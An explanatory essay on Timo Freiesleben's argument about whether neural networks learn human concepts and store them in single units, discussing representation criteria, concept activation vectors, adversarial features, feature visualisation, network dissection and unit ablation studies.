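# Timo Freiesleben on Whether Neural Networks Represent Human Concepts

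## The paper, its question and its definition of representation

Timo Freiesleben is a philosopher of machine learning at LMU Munich. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), he asks whether trained neural networks learn the concepts people use, such as *wheel* or *grass*, and whether single units in the networks store them. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts, along with others that no human uses, and that there is only weak evidence that single units store human concepts.

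He wrote the paper at the University of Tübingen, released it as a preprint in December 2023 and revised it in March 2024. It is now chapter 13 of *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026), an open-access volume that Juan M. Durán and Giorgia Pozzi edited for Springer. (Anyone searching for it should also try "Freisleben", the spelling that the bookseller BookCurl uses.)

### Units, layers and directions

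A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. It consists of layers of simple elements called units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The output is the unit's activation for that input, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. In networks for images, "unit" usually means a channel, or filter, which applies the same weights at every position in the picture and so produces a map of numbers.

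In supervised learning, the kind of training Freiesleben mostly has in mind, engineers give the network labelled examples, a loss function measures how wrong its predictions are, and an algorithm adjusts each weight to reduce the loss. The loss depends only on the outputs and doesn't specify what the layers in between should contain, so researchers have to examine those layers to find out.

One can look for a concept in single units or in directions. In a layer with two units, every input produces two activations, which can be plotted as a point on graph paper with one axis for each unit. Studying a unit means reading the point's position along one axis. Studying a direction means reading its position along any straight line across the sheet, for instance by adding 0.6 times one unit's activation to 0.8 times the other's. A layer with a thousand units has a thousand axes and infinitely many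 other directions, and one of those directions might track *grass* even if no single unit does. Freiesleben's doubts concern units, and he counts a method that works with directions as evidence that networks do learn human concepts.

### The narrative and its three assumptions

Freiesleben attacks a view that he thinks the machine-learning community shares and that he calls "the narrative". On this view, networks now do things that only people used to do, such as classifying videos or producing humanlike text. People rely on concepts for these tasks, seeing images as made up of objects and texts as following grammatical rules. So networks that manage the same tasks must have developed the same concepts, and these must be located in identifiable parts of the network. He names Chris Olah and colleagues as perhaps the strongest proponents of the idea that single units hold these concepts.

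If neural networks did learn human concepts, that would explain why they work so well. It would also suggest that many human categories are natural kinds, groupings that exist in the world whatever anyone's purposes, since a machine with no human upbringing would have arrived at them too. Freiesleben complains that researchers are vague about what it means to represent a concept, and so offer anecdotes when they could offer tests. He identifies and checks three assumptions: that networks work well, that they learn human concepts, and that single units represent those concepts.

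Freiesleben accepts that networks work well, meaning that they come close to the best possible predictor. Which predictor is best depends on the loss function. If every misclassification is equally bad, the best predictor names the most probable class given the input. If the loss is the squared error of a numerical estimate, it is the conditional expectation E[Y | X], the average value of the target Y among cases with the input X. Theory does not guarantee that training finds the best predictor. A well-known theorem shows that a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but it does not show whether training will find the right weights. Networks also often have more weights than training examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly and still miss the best predictor. Freiesleben therefore bases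 his judgment on how networks have performed in areas from speech and text to medical diagnosis. He limits it to static settings, where new cases resemble the training data, and notes failures even there, such as a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

The husky classifier also shows a gap in the narrative. Good predictions establish only a network's outputs for the inputs it is likely to meet, and many different internal processes can produce the same outputs. The classifier relied on snow, which is a human concept but the wrong one for telling dogs from wolves.

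Freiesleben finds evidence both for and against the view that neural networks learn human concepts. Engineers can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which suggests that those parts hold something general. But noise that no person would notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. He thinks networks probably learn some human and some non-human concepts. He is most critical of the claim that single units represent human concepts. He argues that the units researchers propose often respond only weakly to their supposed concepts, and that removing them does much less damage than losing the concept should.

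### Concepts by what they do

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. Freiesleben takes no side and looks at what having a concept enables someone to do. It lets them sort things and perform tasks. Someone with the concept *metro* can tell fairly reliably that the systems in Munich and London are metros and that other things are not. A child has the concept of addition if she can solve moderately difficult sums that are new to her. She may have it only in part, adding positive numbers correctly but making mistakes with negative ones. Concepts can also be combined, for example to define a metro line by its stops, but Freiesleben sets this aside and works with sorting and task performance, the roles he considers essential.

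A *human* concept, on his definition, is one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. This definition is easy to meet, and the concepts that meet it change over time. *Smartphone* was not a human concept a century ago, and hunters 100,000 years ago probably had concepts that nobody now understands. A non-human concept can also become a human one. If a researcher finds that a network relies on some odd texture, learns to spot it and explains it to a colleague, the texture becomes a human concept even though the network has not changed. So the claim that a network has learned non-human concepts is partly a claim about which concepts people have at the time.

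Then comes the definition on which the rest of the paper depends. A prediction model represents a learned concept C in a model part U, Freiesleben writes, if two conditions hold:

- *Coactivation*: U becomes active when the model receives instances of C.
- *Functional role*: removing or manipulating U takes away or changes what C does in the prediction.

Newton's theory of gravity represents mass in the variable *m*, because the theory predicts that a greater mass pulls more strongly on other bodies. A network would represent addition in a unit if the unit became active whenever the network added, and if the network could no longer solve common addition problems without the unit.

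As the comparison with Newton suggests, Freiesleben means representation in the scientific sense, in which an equation or a model stands for something in the world, not mental representation. A finding that some unit represents *cat* would not imply that the network thinks about cats. The two cases differ, though, because physicists settled by convention that *m* stands for mass, while no convention settles what the 214th unit of a layer stands for. In a network, the two conditions have to establish this instead, so they need to be fairly exact.

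### Where the definition is loose

Freiesleben's conditions for representation are not stated precisely enough. Read literally, his "if" makes them only sufficient, so anything that meets both represents the concept, but a unit that fails one might still represent it. His case against single units also requires functional role to be necessary, because he treats the small effect of removing a unit as evidence that the unit does not represent its supposed concept. He later asks researchers to check for coactivation "AND" functional role, in capitals. Definitions often say "if" and mean "if and only if", and his should be read that way because his criticism of the experiments depends on it.

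Freiesleben doesn't say how strongly a part must respond, or how much damage its removal must do. David Bau and colleagues counted an image unit as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the area of its strongest activity and the region people had labelled was at least 4 per cent of the area the two covered together. Freiesleben calls this surprisingly low, which seems right, but his complaint implies that some higher threshold would be enough. In a footnote he grants that perfect representation is the exception and that models mostly represent approximately. This fits his view that people have concepts by degrees, but it fits poorly with a yes-or-no verdict on units. His requirement for functional role also changes within the paper. The definition requires only that manipulating the part *changes* what the concept does, which might be true of a great many units, but the closing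 challenge to researchers requires that removing the part *destroy* the concept's role.

Researchers also need to know what a concept's role is. This is easy for addition, which gives sums. It is much less obvious what *grass* should do in a network that labels scenes, and a researcher who hasn't decided in advance can interpret almost any change in the output as the loss of that concept.

A bigger gap is that the definition doesn't restrict what a part does when the concept is absent. Freiesleben's coactivation condition requires only activity in the presence of instances, so a unit that is active for every input meets it. The problem is more pressing in his March 2024 revision, which states the conditions for a "model part" instead of the unit of the December 2023 version (the addition example still uses "unit"). The change is sensible because a part can be a composition of many elements,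 such as a group of units or a direction, which lets the definition cover concepts that a network spreads out. But nothing limits the size of a part. A whole layer is active whenever a cat appears, and removing the layer ends the network's ability to recognise cats, so under the definition the layer represents *cat*, as well as *dog*, *wheel* and everything else the network can recognise. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, warns of this kind of emptiness in machine learning, where researchers use the word so liberally that any causal step between input and output counts as a representation. To avoid it, Freiesleben would have to add that the part responds to this concept more than to others, and that removing the part harms recognition of this concept more than recognition of others.

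### Harding's criteria

Jacqueline Harding, a philosopher at Stanford, worked on the same problem for language models. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding 2023) proposes three criteria, which she calls building blocks for a theory of representation rather than necessary and sufficient conditions. She applies them to the pattern of activations that a whole set of inputs produces at some point in the network, so she does not start with the question of single units.

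Her *information* criterion says that the pattern must carry information about a property, for example whether a word is a noun or a verb. The measure is mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before seeing the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. To test whether the activations carry information about Z, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. The probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a small error guarantees that the activations carry a certain amount of information about Z. Harding does not say how small the error must be, so Freiesleben is not alone in leaving out a threshold. But her criterion does exclude the unit that is always on, because if its activation is the same for every input,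 it carries no information about any property.

The criterion also covers cases that coactivation misses. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a toy network that checks, as one step in a longer comparison, whether two numbers are the same. One unit subtracts the second number from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative results with zero. Exactly one unit is active when the numbers differ, and neither is active when they are the same. Since either unit can also be inactive when the numbers differ, only the pair represents the concept *same*, and it does so by being inactive. Switching both units off would make the rest of the network proceed as if the two numbers were always the same, so it would not delete the concept.

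Harding's *use* criterion, that the system must use the information to perform its task, is close to Freiesleben's functional role, but she is stricter about the experiment. The intervention must make the activations less informative about the property, which setting them to zero may not do, and must leave them otherwise unchanged. In her example, the language model BERT chooses between "waves" and "wave" to complete a sentence about a man with some children. Suppose BERT chooses correctly because it uses information about both which nouns are plural and how the sentence is structured. Trying to erase the information about plurals might also damage the information about structure, so a wrong answer would not show that BERT had relied on the plurals. Removing a unit that has several functions carries the same risk.

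Only one of Harding's criteria, *misrepresentation*, has no counterpart in Freiesleben. It requires that activations can represent the property incorrectly. Harding imagines BERT rejecting the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explaining the error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Freiesleben's conditions do not allow such an explanation. If a supposed cat unit becomes active for a picture of a fox, one could say that the unit represents *cat* and this activation was a mistake, or that it represents something broader, such as *furry animal with pointed ears*. Under his definition, the activation only means that the unit matches *cat* less closely. That is awkward because he treats loose matches as evidence against representation, and a unit that matches *cat* poorly may match some other concept very well.

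Yetman would drop the misrepresentation criterion. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right serves a driver who keeps to them as well as a perfect map would. Someone who holds the compass the wrong way round will reliably fail even with a perfect map. So the accuracy of a representation does not by itself explain success or failure. This is a fair point about explaining behaviour, but it helps less with the fox, where the difficulty is saying which concept the unit represents.

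## The view that networks learn human concepts

To sort new photographs of animals, a network has to learn something that dogs share and cats lack, because memorising old photographs isn't enough. People tell the animals apart by features such as ears, muzzles and fur, which work because the animals differ in those ways. So a network that learns from the same animals should end up with much the same distinctions, even if nobody builds them in.

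The best evidence for this view comes from systems that had little chance to copy people. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. According to The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts*, McGrath and colleagues compared its activations with concepts that chess players use. They found that AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces first and then, in a short burst, basic opening knowledge.

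Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes a similar result in physics. Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict a simulated pendulum's future position from its past positions, and forced it to compress those positions into three numbers. One number tracked the damping constant, another tracked the spring constant, and the third barely varied. Physicists use the same two constants to describe this motion, though nobody had given them to SciNet. But the motion depended on only two constants and SciNet had only three numbers to represent it, whereas an ordinary image classifier has thousands of units and many more ways to get the right answer.

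### What training rewards

Freiesleben starts from what supervised training rewards, namely predictions that come from good estimates of P(Y | X), the probability of each answer Y given the input X. Suppose that the loss is squared error and that the network predicts the number c for an input x. Its expected loss is

E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)²

The variance doesn't depend on c, so the loss is smallest when the second term is zero, which happens when c is the conditional mean. If half the houses with a certain description sell for 200,000 euros and half for 300,000, the best prediction is 250,000, although no such house sells at that price.

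The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. The expected loss of answering class c is therefore 1 − P(Y = c | X = x), so the best answer is the most probable class. If a blurred photograph shows a leopard with probability 0.6, a cheetah with probability 0.3 and an elephant with probability 0.1, the expected loss is 0.4 for "leopard", 0.7 for "cheetah" and 0.9 for "elephant".

Neither formula contains a term for concepts. In a 2022 paper, Freiesleben and his co-authors went further and argued that networks represent only conditional probabilities. In his later chapter, he treats that as one possibility among several. This is more sensible, because a network could use concepts to estimate the probabilities.

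Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It might use the shape of the object, which defines the class, or cues that people also use, such as pleats and shoelaces. It might instead use a texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or an accident of the dataset, such as a background colour that happens to appear with the shoes. If all of these match the labels in the training and test photographs, they give the same accuracy, so the accuracy doesn't show which one the network uses.

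### Transfer learning

Engineers who need a new image classifier often adapt one that is already trained, which works well even with few new examples. Freiesleben concludes that networks learn more than accidental patterns in their datasets, because those patterns would be useless elsewhere. This seems mostly right, though an accidental pattern can still be useful if both datasets share it. For example, a network that associates huskies with snow will do well on any other dataset in which the huskies stand in snow.

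Transfer learning does not show that the features a network reuses are human concepts. A network might use a texture too fine for people to notice to distinguish sweaters from shoes, then reuse it to distinguish curtains from tables. Freiesleben recognizes this and turns to a method that tests for human concepts directly.

### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. She runs photographs of striped things and random photographs through the network and records the activations in one layer. Then she trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

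In a layer with two units, the boundary might be the line 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ = 3, where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations. A striped photograph with activations (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, which is more than 3, so it falls on the striped side. A random photograph with activations (2, 1) gives 2 and falls on the other side. The vector is v = (0.6, 0.8).

The next step is to find out whether a small move along v would raise the network's score for *zebra*. If h(a) is that score as a function of the layer's activations, the sensitivity to stripes is the directional derivative

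S = ∇h(a) · v

where the gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each unit's activation. The researcher calculates S for many photographs of zebras. With four of them, the results might be:

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Derivative along v |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| C | (−2, 1) | −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4 |
| D | (0, 3) | 0 + 2.4 = 2.4 |

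The TCAV score is the share of photographs with a positive derivative, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Photograph B counts as much as D, although its derivative is a twelfth as large. Kim and colleagues mention that the score could take size into account.

A classifier will produce some vector even for a meaningless set of photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a spurious result in which dots seemed to matter for classifying zebras.

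They applied the method to two widely used image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. The concept *red* turned out to be important for the class *fire engine*, and *female* was highly relevant to *apron*, although neither concept was among the classes that the networks had learned to name. (Freiesleben's summary adds yellow and blue for fire engines, but the text by Kim and colleagues names only red.)

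They also tried TCAV on a case where they could check the answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, some of them wrong. They then tested the networks on images without captions, where only networks that had relied on the captions would do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched the results.

This is good evidence that networks learn some human concepts, and it covers both of Freiesleben's conditions in a weak form. The linear classifier tests whether the layer responds differently when the concept is present, and the derivative tests whether that response affects the prediction. But the derivative describes only the effect of a very small change, and more stripes might raise the zebra score even in a network that would recognise zebras without stripes.

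Freiesleben also points out a problem with the examples. If the only orange objects in a researcher's collection are basketballs, the vector for *basketball* may be a vector for *orange*. She can add oranges and blue basketballs, but that only removes the confusions she has thought of. And since she has to supply examples of every concept she tests, TCAV cannot find concepts that nobody has. Even if it finds many human concepts, it doesn't show what share of the network's concepts they make up.

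### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, often invisibly, to make a network get it wrong, like the image of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon. Freiesleben argues that such attacks would not be possible if networks had learned all the human concepts and no others. His main evidence that non-human concepts can be useful comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019).

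They define a feature f as a function that gives every image x a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if it goes along with the correct label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

A useful feature is robust if it remains useful after an adversary makes the most damaging small change possible to each image. Useful features that fail this test are non-robust. They help the network classify ordinary photographs, but an adversary can use them to mislead it.

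To find out how much a network can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that an ordinary network would put it in a different class. They then labelled the image with that class. A person would see, for example, a normal dog labelled *cat*. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

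When they chose the new classes at random, the network classified 63.3 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and about 10 per cent by guessing. In a harder version, they changed the classes by a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labelled a cat. Anything the new network learned about the visible dog would make it call real dogs cats, but it still classified 43.7 per cent correctly. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the figures were 87.9 per cent for random classes and 64.4 per cent for the fixed rule.

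Visible features can't explain these results. Gabriel Goh found that a little useful information from them leaks into the random version, but under the fixed rule a network relying on them would consistently give the wrong answer. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a network that resists attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that did well on both normal and attacked photographs. The same data therefore contain both robust and non-robust features, and a network can learn from either, which fits Freiesleben's mixed verdict.

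Work by Ilyas and colleagues also weakens the argument from transfer learning. They trained five network designs on images relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these images also tended to be the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network. Different networks apparently learn the same non-robust features, so a feature can be quite general without being one that people use.

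Some later work makes non-robust features look less alien. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that features as useful as natural ones should also let a network learn good general representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the name "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than useful features. A single misclassified panda therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned a non-human concept. The relabelling experiments are much better evidence, because the features in them had to work on new photographs.

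Freiesleben's argument also has a weakness. His example of a non-human concept is the typical texture of a sweater, which people don't use to recognise sweaters. But he defines a human concept as one that somebody uses and can communicate about, and people often talk about knitted textures. Kim and colleagues even made a concept activation vector for *knitted*. Adversarial examples often show only that a network relies on concepts people don't use for a particular task, not on concepts that nobody has. Freiesleben's claim that these examples show networks giving features the wrong importance is more convincing. A panda's shape should determine how a network classifies it, even if its texture resembles a gibbon's.

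### Concepts or proxies

Boge agrees that networks develop something that works like a concept, but he thinks it is usually only a stand-in, which he calls a functional concept proxy. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in one set of tasks but not in some others. His example is an image generator that learned to produce greyish-violet smudges along with bedrooms. A person would never connect beds with smudges this way, so Boge concludes that the generator had learned which patterns of pixels go together and had no concept of a bed.

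Boge also finds it contrived to explain adversarial examples, in which a few changed pixels alter a network's answer, by crediting the network with alien concepts. If a wanted man got past a police check by putting on a little make-up, nobody would explain it by saying that the officer had alien concepts.

Part of this disagreement is about words. For Freiesleben, a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has the concept of addition in part, while under Boge's definition what she has could be called a proxy. Boge also requires a concept to connect with other concepts and grow richer as those connections multiply, whereas Freiesleben leaves aside how concepts combine. Boge requires little of a proxy, and accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has one for *person*, though only because its designers put it there. Calling something a proxy is therefore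 not very informative until one knows which tasks it fails at.

Freiesleben criticized this view more strongly in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a paper on explainable AI (XAI) that he wrote with Gunnar König, a statistician then at LMU Munich. The fifth "misconception" in the paper is that current networks accidentally learn human concepts. Freiesleben and König argue that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate, and that training puts no such pressure on a network. People also face many different tasks, while a network that performs one simple classification can rely on shortcuts.

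These arguments remove a reason to expect human concepts, but they don't show that networks lack them. AlphaZero had nobody to communicate with either, and it still learned what the chess pieces are worth. The argument from communication is even weaker for language models, which learn from text that people wrote in order to communicate. In his more moderate chapter, Freiesleben expects more from models that generate data, because generating takes a richer set of concepts than classifying.

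His 2026 paper on construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure) deals with the capabilities that researchers infer from benchmark scores, not with the concepts inside a network.

### Concepts that people do not have yet

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from his trainer. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds by finding a real and general pattern for which we have no concept. Scientists could then use its predictions without understanding them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise notes that a network may predict directly from observations without representing an explicit theory.

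Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people can learn new chess concepts from a neural network in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025). They searched AlphaZero's activations for vectors that represented such concepts, and kept those that seemed novel compared with human games and that they could teach to another network. They then gave four grandmasters puzzles that illustrated the concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions and tested them on further puzzles, where the grandmasters improved. But they tested only four players, used different puzzles before and after the lessons and describe no control group, so practice or easier puzzles might explain some of the gain.

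Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". The drop alone doesn't establish that, since those layers might discard information the network no longer needs to choose a move.

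Freiesleben's definition gives an odd result for a concept that a grandmaster has learned from AlphaZero. It isn't a human concept until she can discuss it effectively with another player, even though a human already has it and uses it at the board. It would be more useful to ask which of a network's concepts people can learn. The chess study doesn't show how many they can't, because Schut and colleagues selected for teachable concepts. Freiesleben suspects that, if prediction is the only goal, the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do, but he calls this speculation.

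## The view that single units stand for concepts

A network that has learned the concept *wheel* could represent it anywhere in the network. A single unit would be the most convenient place for researchers, who could then read the concept from one activation and switch the unit off to see its effect. Between 2017 and 2020, two groups reported many units in image networks that seemed to stand for single concepts.

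One group formed around Chris Olah. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared the study of single units to the discovery of cells under the microscope. After studying units for thousands of hours, mostly in GoogLeNet, they believed that units are typically understandable and that one can read algorithms off the weights between them. For example, one unit detected cars by responding to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. They called their claims speculative. The main one is broader than Freiesleben's summary suggests, because they held that the basic parts of a network correspond to directions, which are often but not always single units.

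### Feature visualisation

To find out what a unit responds to, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, made pictures that activate it as strongly as possible. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the unit's activation:

x ← x + η ∇ₓa(x)

Here x is the image, a(x) is the unit's activation and η sets the step size. Unlike training, this procedure changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Used alone, it produces noisy patterns related to adversarial examples. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that still activated the unit after these changes could build up. After about 2,500 steps, many of the pictures showed recognisable things such as fur or balls.

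Freiesleben objects that such a picture may not represent the unit well, because it depends on the starting noise and on the exact goal of the optimisation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had raised this problem themselves, and they had a reasonable way of checking for it. One of their pictures suggested that a unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. When they made several pictures at once and favoured differences between them, some had no eyes, but all shared the texture of the fur. They then looked for photographs that activated the unit and found, among the dogs, a spoon of similar colour and texture.

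He also objects that people have to interpret the pictures and tend to find the concepts they expect. His own example illustrates this. He reproduces three pictures made for one GoogLeNet unit and sees cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies in them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert listed cats, foxes and cars for this unit, and Olah and colleagues later listed cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, but neither list includes bees. Olah and colleagues call the unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, whereas Freiesleben asks whether such unrepresentative pictures can show that the unit means anything at all. The view's supposed defenders had already conceded a good deal. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took such units as a sign that single units may not be the right parts to study, and *Zoom In* later called them a major challenge.

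Freiesleben's most serious objection is that the pictures don't show a unit's functional role. A unit might respond to cat heads without helping the network to recognise cats. The objection holds for the pictures, but Olah and colleagues had further evidence for their best example, a family of units that detect curves at different angles. They tested these units on artificial curves and found that later units use them to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is good evidence about how the units work inside the network. But none of these tests involved removing the units and measuring the effect on classification, and a curve is a much simpler concept than a cat.

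### Network dissection

The other group, at MIT, replaced the human viewer with a measurement. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most of these concepts, people had marked exactly which pixels belonged to the concept.

For each unit, they ran all the images through the network and found the cutoff that only the highest 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceeded. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image, marked the region M above the cutoff and compared it with the region L that carried the concept's label:

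IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The numerator is the area the two regions share, and the denominator is the area they cover together, each summed over the images. The researchers gave each unit the label of its best-matching concept. Their 4 per cent threshold for counting a unit as a detector is an IoU of 0.04.

Freiesleben finds these numbers unimpressive. Even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.30, which he takes to mean that the regions "match only to 30%". The figure is plausible, since *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, reports values above 0.25 for its best bus and airplane units. But IoU is a strict measure of overlap. If two regions of 100 pixels share 46, they cover 154 together, and the IoU is 46/154, or about 0.30, although nearly half of each region lies inside the other.

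The cutoff also limits the score. Each unit's region covers 0.5 per cent of the dataset whatever the size of the concept. If a concept covers 5 per cent, a unit whose whole region lies inside it still scores only 0.5/5, or 0.10. The effect of the 0.04 threshold therefore depends heavily on the concept's size:

| Share of the dataset the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's region that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
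|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

These limits are approximate, because Bau and colleagues left out images that had no labels of the relevant type. For a small object, the threshold is as lax as Freiesleben thinks, since a unit can meet it with more than nine tenths of its strongest activity outside the object. For something as large as sky or wall, the threshold may be impossible to reach. Freiesleben is right that Bau and colleagues gave no reason for choosing 0.04. They reported only that other thresholds left the ranking of the networks unchanged.

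Outlining an object is also harder than noticing it. A later study by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a network that had learned to name scenes such as airfields and hangars. One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, under a slightly looser cutoff of 1 per cent. Even the program used to label the images, which was built to outline objects, had an average IoU of only 0.234 on objects. But the unit's peak activation alone separated photographs of airplanes from photographs of other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. This accuracy is more relevant to coactivation than the unit's IoU.

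Freiesleben's other figures are more damaging to the view. He finds that only a small fraction of units in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, exceed the threshold, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The figures are low partly because of the method. A unit can't score well for a concept that isn't on the list, and the comparison of networks covered only the last convolutional layer, while colours and textures appear mostly in earlier ones. But a minority of matching units doesn't show that networks store all their concepts in single units.

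He also counts up to 37 ResNet units for *airplane* alone. These units may differ from one another, since according to the longer account, units for the same kind of object can respond to quite different appearances.

Räz (2023) raises a more basic problem in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*. Where people see an airplane, a network may have picked up a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and a good overlap with airplanes doesn't distinguish the two. If *shiny tube* isn't on the list of concepts, the method can't find it. Freiesleben presents Räz as finding the evidence for concepts in single units compelling, but this overstates Räz's view, which is closer to Freiesleben's own. Räz thinks the methods show that networks learn relations between concepts, but he calls the detection of particular concepts unreliable and says that networks don't represent them in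 single units, or not only there. He proposes combining methods with different weaknesses and testing them on artificial data in which researchers have labelled the intermediate concepts.

### The rotation test

With 1,197 concepts to choose from and a low threshold, some units would match something by chance. Bau and colleagues checked whether this explained their results by rotating the axes of a layer at random and dissecting the new axes as if they were units.

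With two units, the new axes might be b₁ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ and b₂ = −0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂. An image with activations (3, 4) then has coordinates (5, 0) on the new axes. The rotation loses no information because it can be reversed, and a network that reverses it before the next layer gives exactly the same outputs. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the new axes should match about as many concepts as the old ones.

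A full rotation cut the number of distinct concepts matched by 80 per cent in the 256-unit last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network. Smaller rotations cut it by less. The longer account repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, and the number of concepts matched fell in both.

This test provides the best evidence that units are special. It used the same list of concepts and the same threshold for both sets of axes, so a lax threshold can't explain the difference. Freiesleben mentions the test but gives it little weight, perhaps because it addresses only coactivation. The test also compares units only with random directions, and a direction chosen to fit a concept might do better than any unit.

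The test also raises a difficulty for the view. The rotated network is just as accurate as the original, so good performance doesn't require concepts to line up with units. A network can learn from the rotated version too. When the MIT group retrained AlexNet's later layers, the network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9 per cent with the originals.

### Removing units

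In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested how individual units contribute to classification. They set a unit's weights to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well the network still classified each kind of scene. In AlexNet, removing a unit that responded to beds barely changed overall accuracy across 365 kinds of scene, from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one kind of scene by over 10 points.

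Freiesleben puts the average loss for a class at around 8 per cent and calls it relatively small. He presumably means the average loss for the scene that each unit's removal harmed most, since the average over all scenes was below 1 point. Zhou and colleagues call the damage to particular scenes significant, and for a single unit it does seem large. Picking the worst of 365 results will always make the damage look large, but they found that removing randomly rotated axes did less damage in the same comparison.

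The disagreement is partly about how much damage to expect. Bedrooms also contain lamps and wardrobes, so a network that had completely lost the concept *bed* might still recognise many of them. *Bed* wasn't one of the network's possible answers, so the experiment couldn't directly measure whether the network could still detect beds.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the concepts a unit matches predict which scene its removal will harm most. They trained a simple classifier on the units of three networks and tested it on two others, where it was right 38.7 per cent of the time. Guessing among 365 scenes would succeed less than 0.3 per cent of the time, so the concepts a unit matches are informative about its function, though far from a complete description of it.

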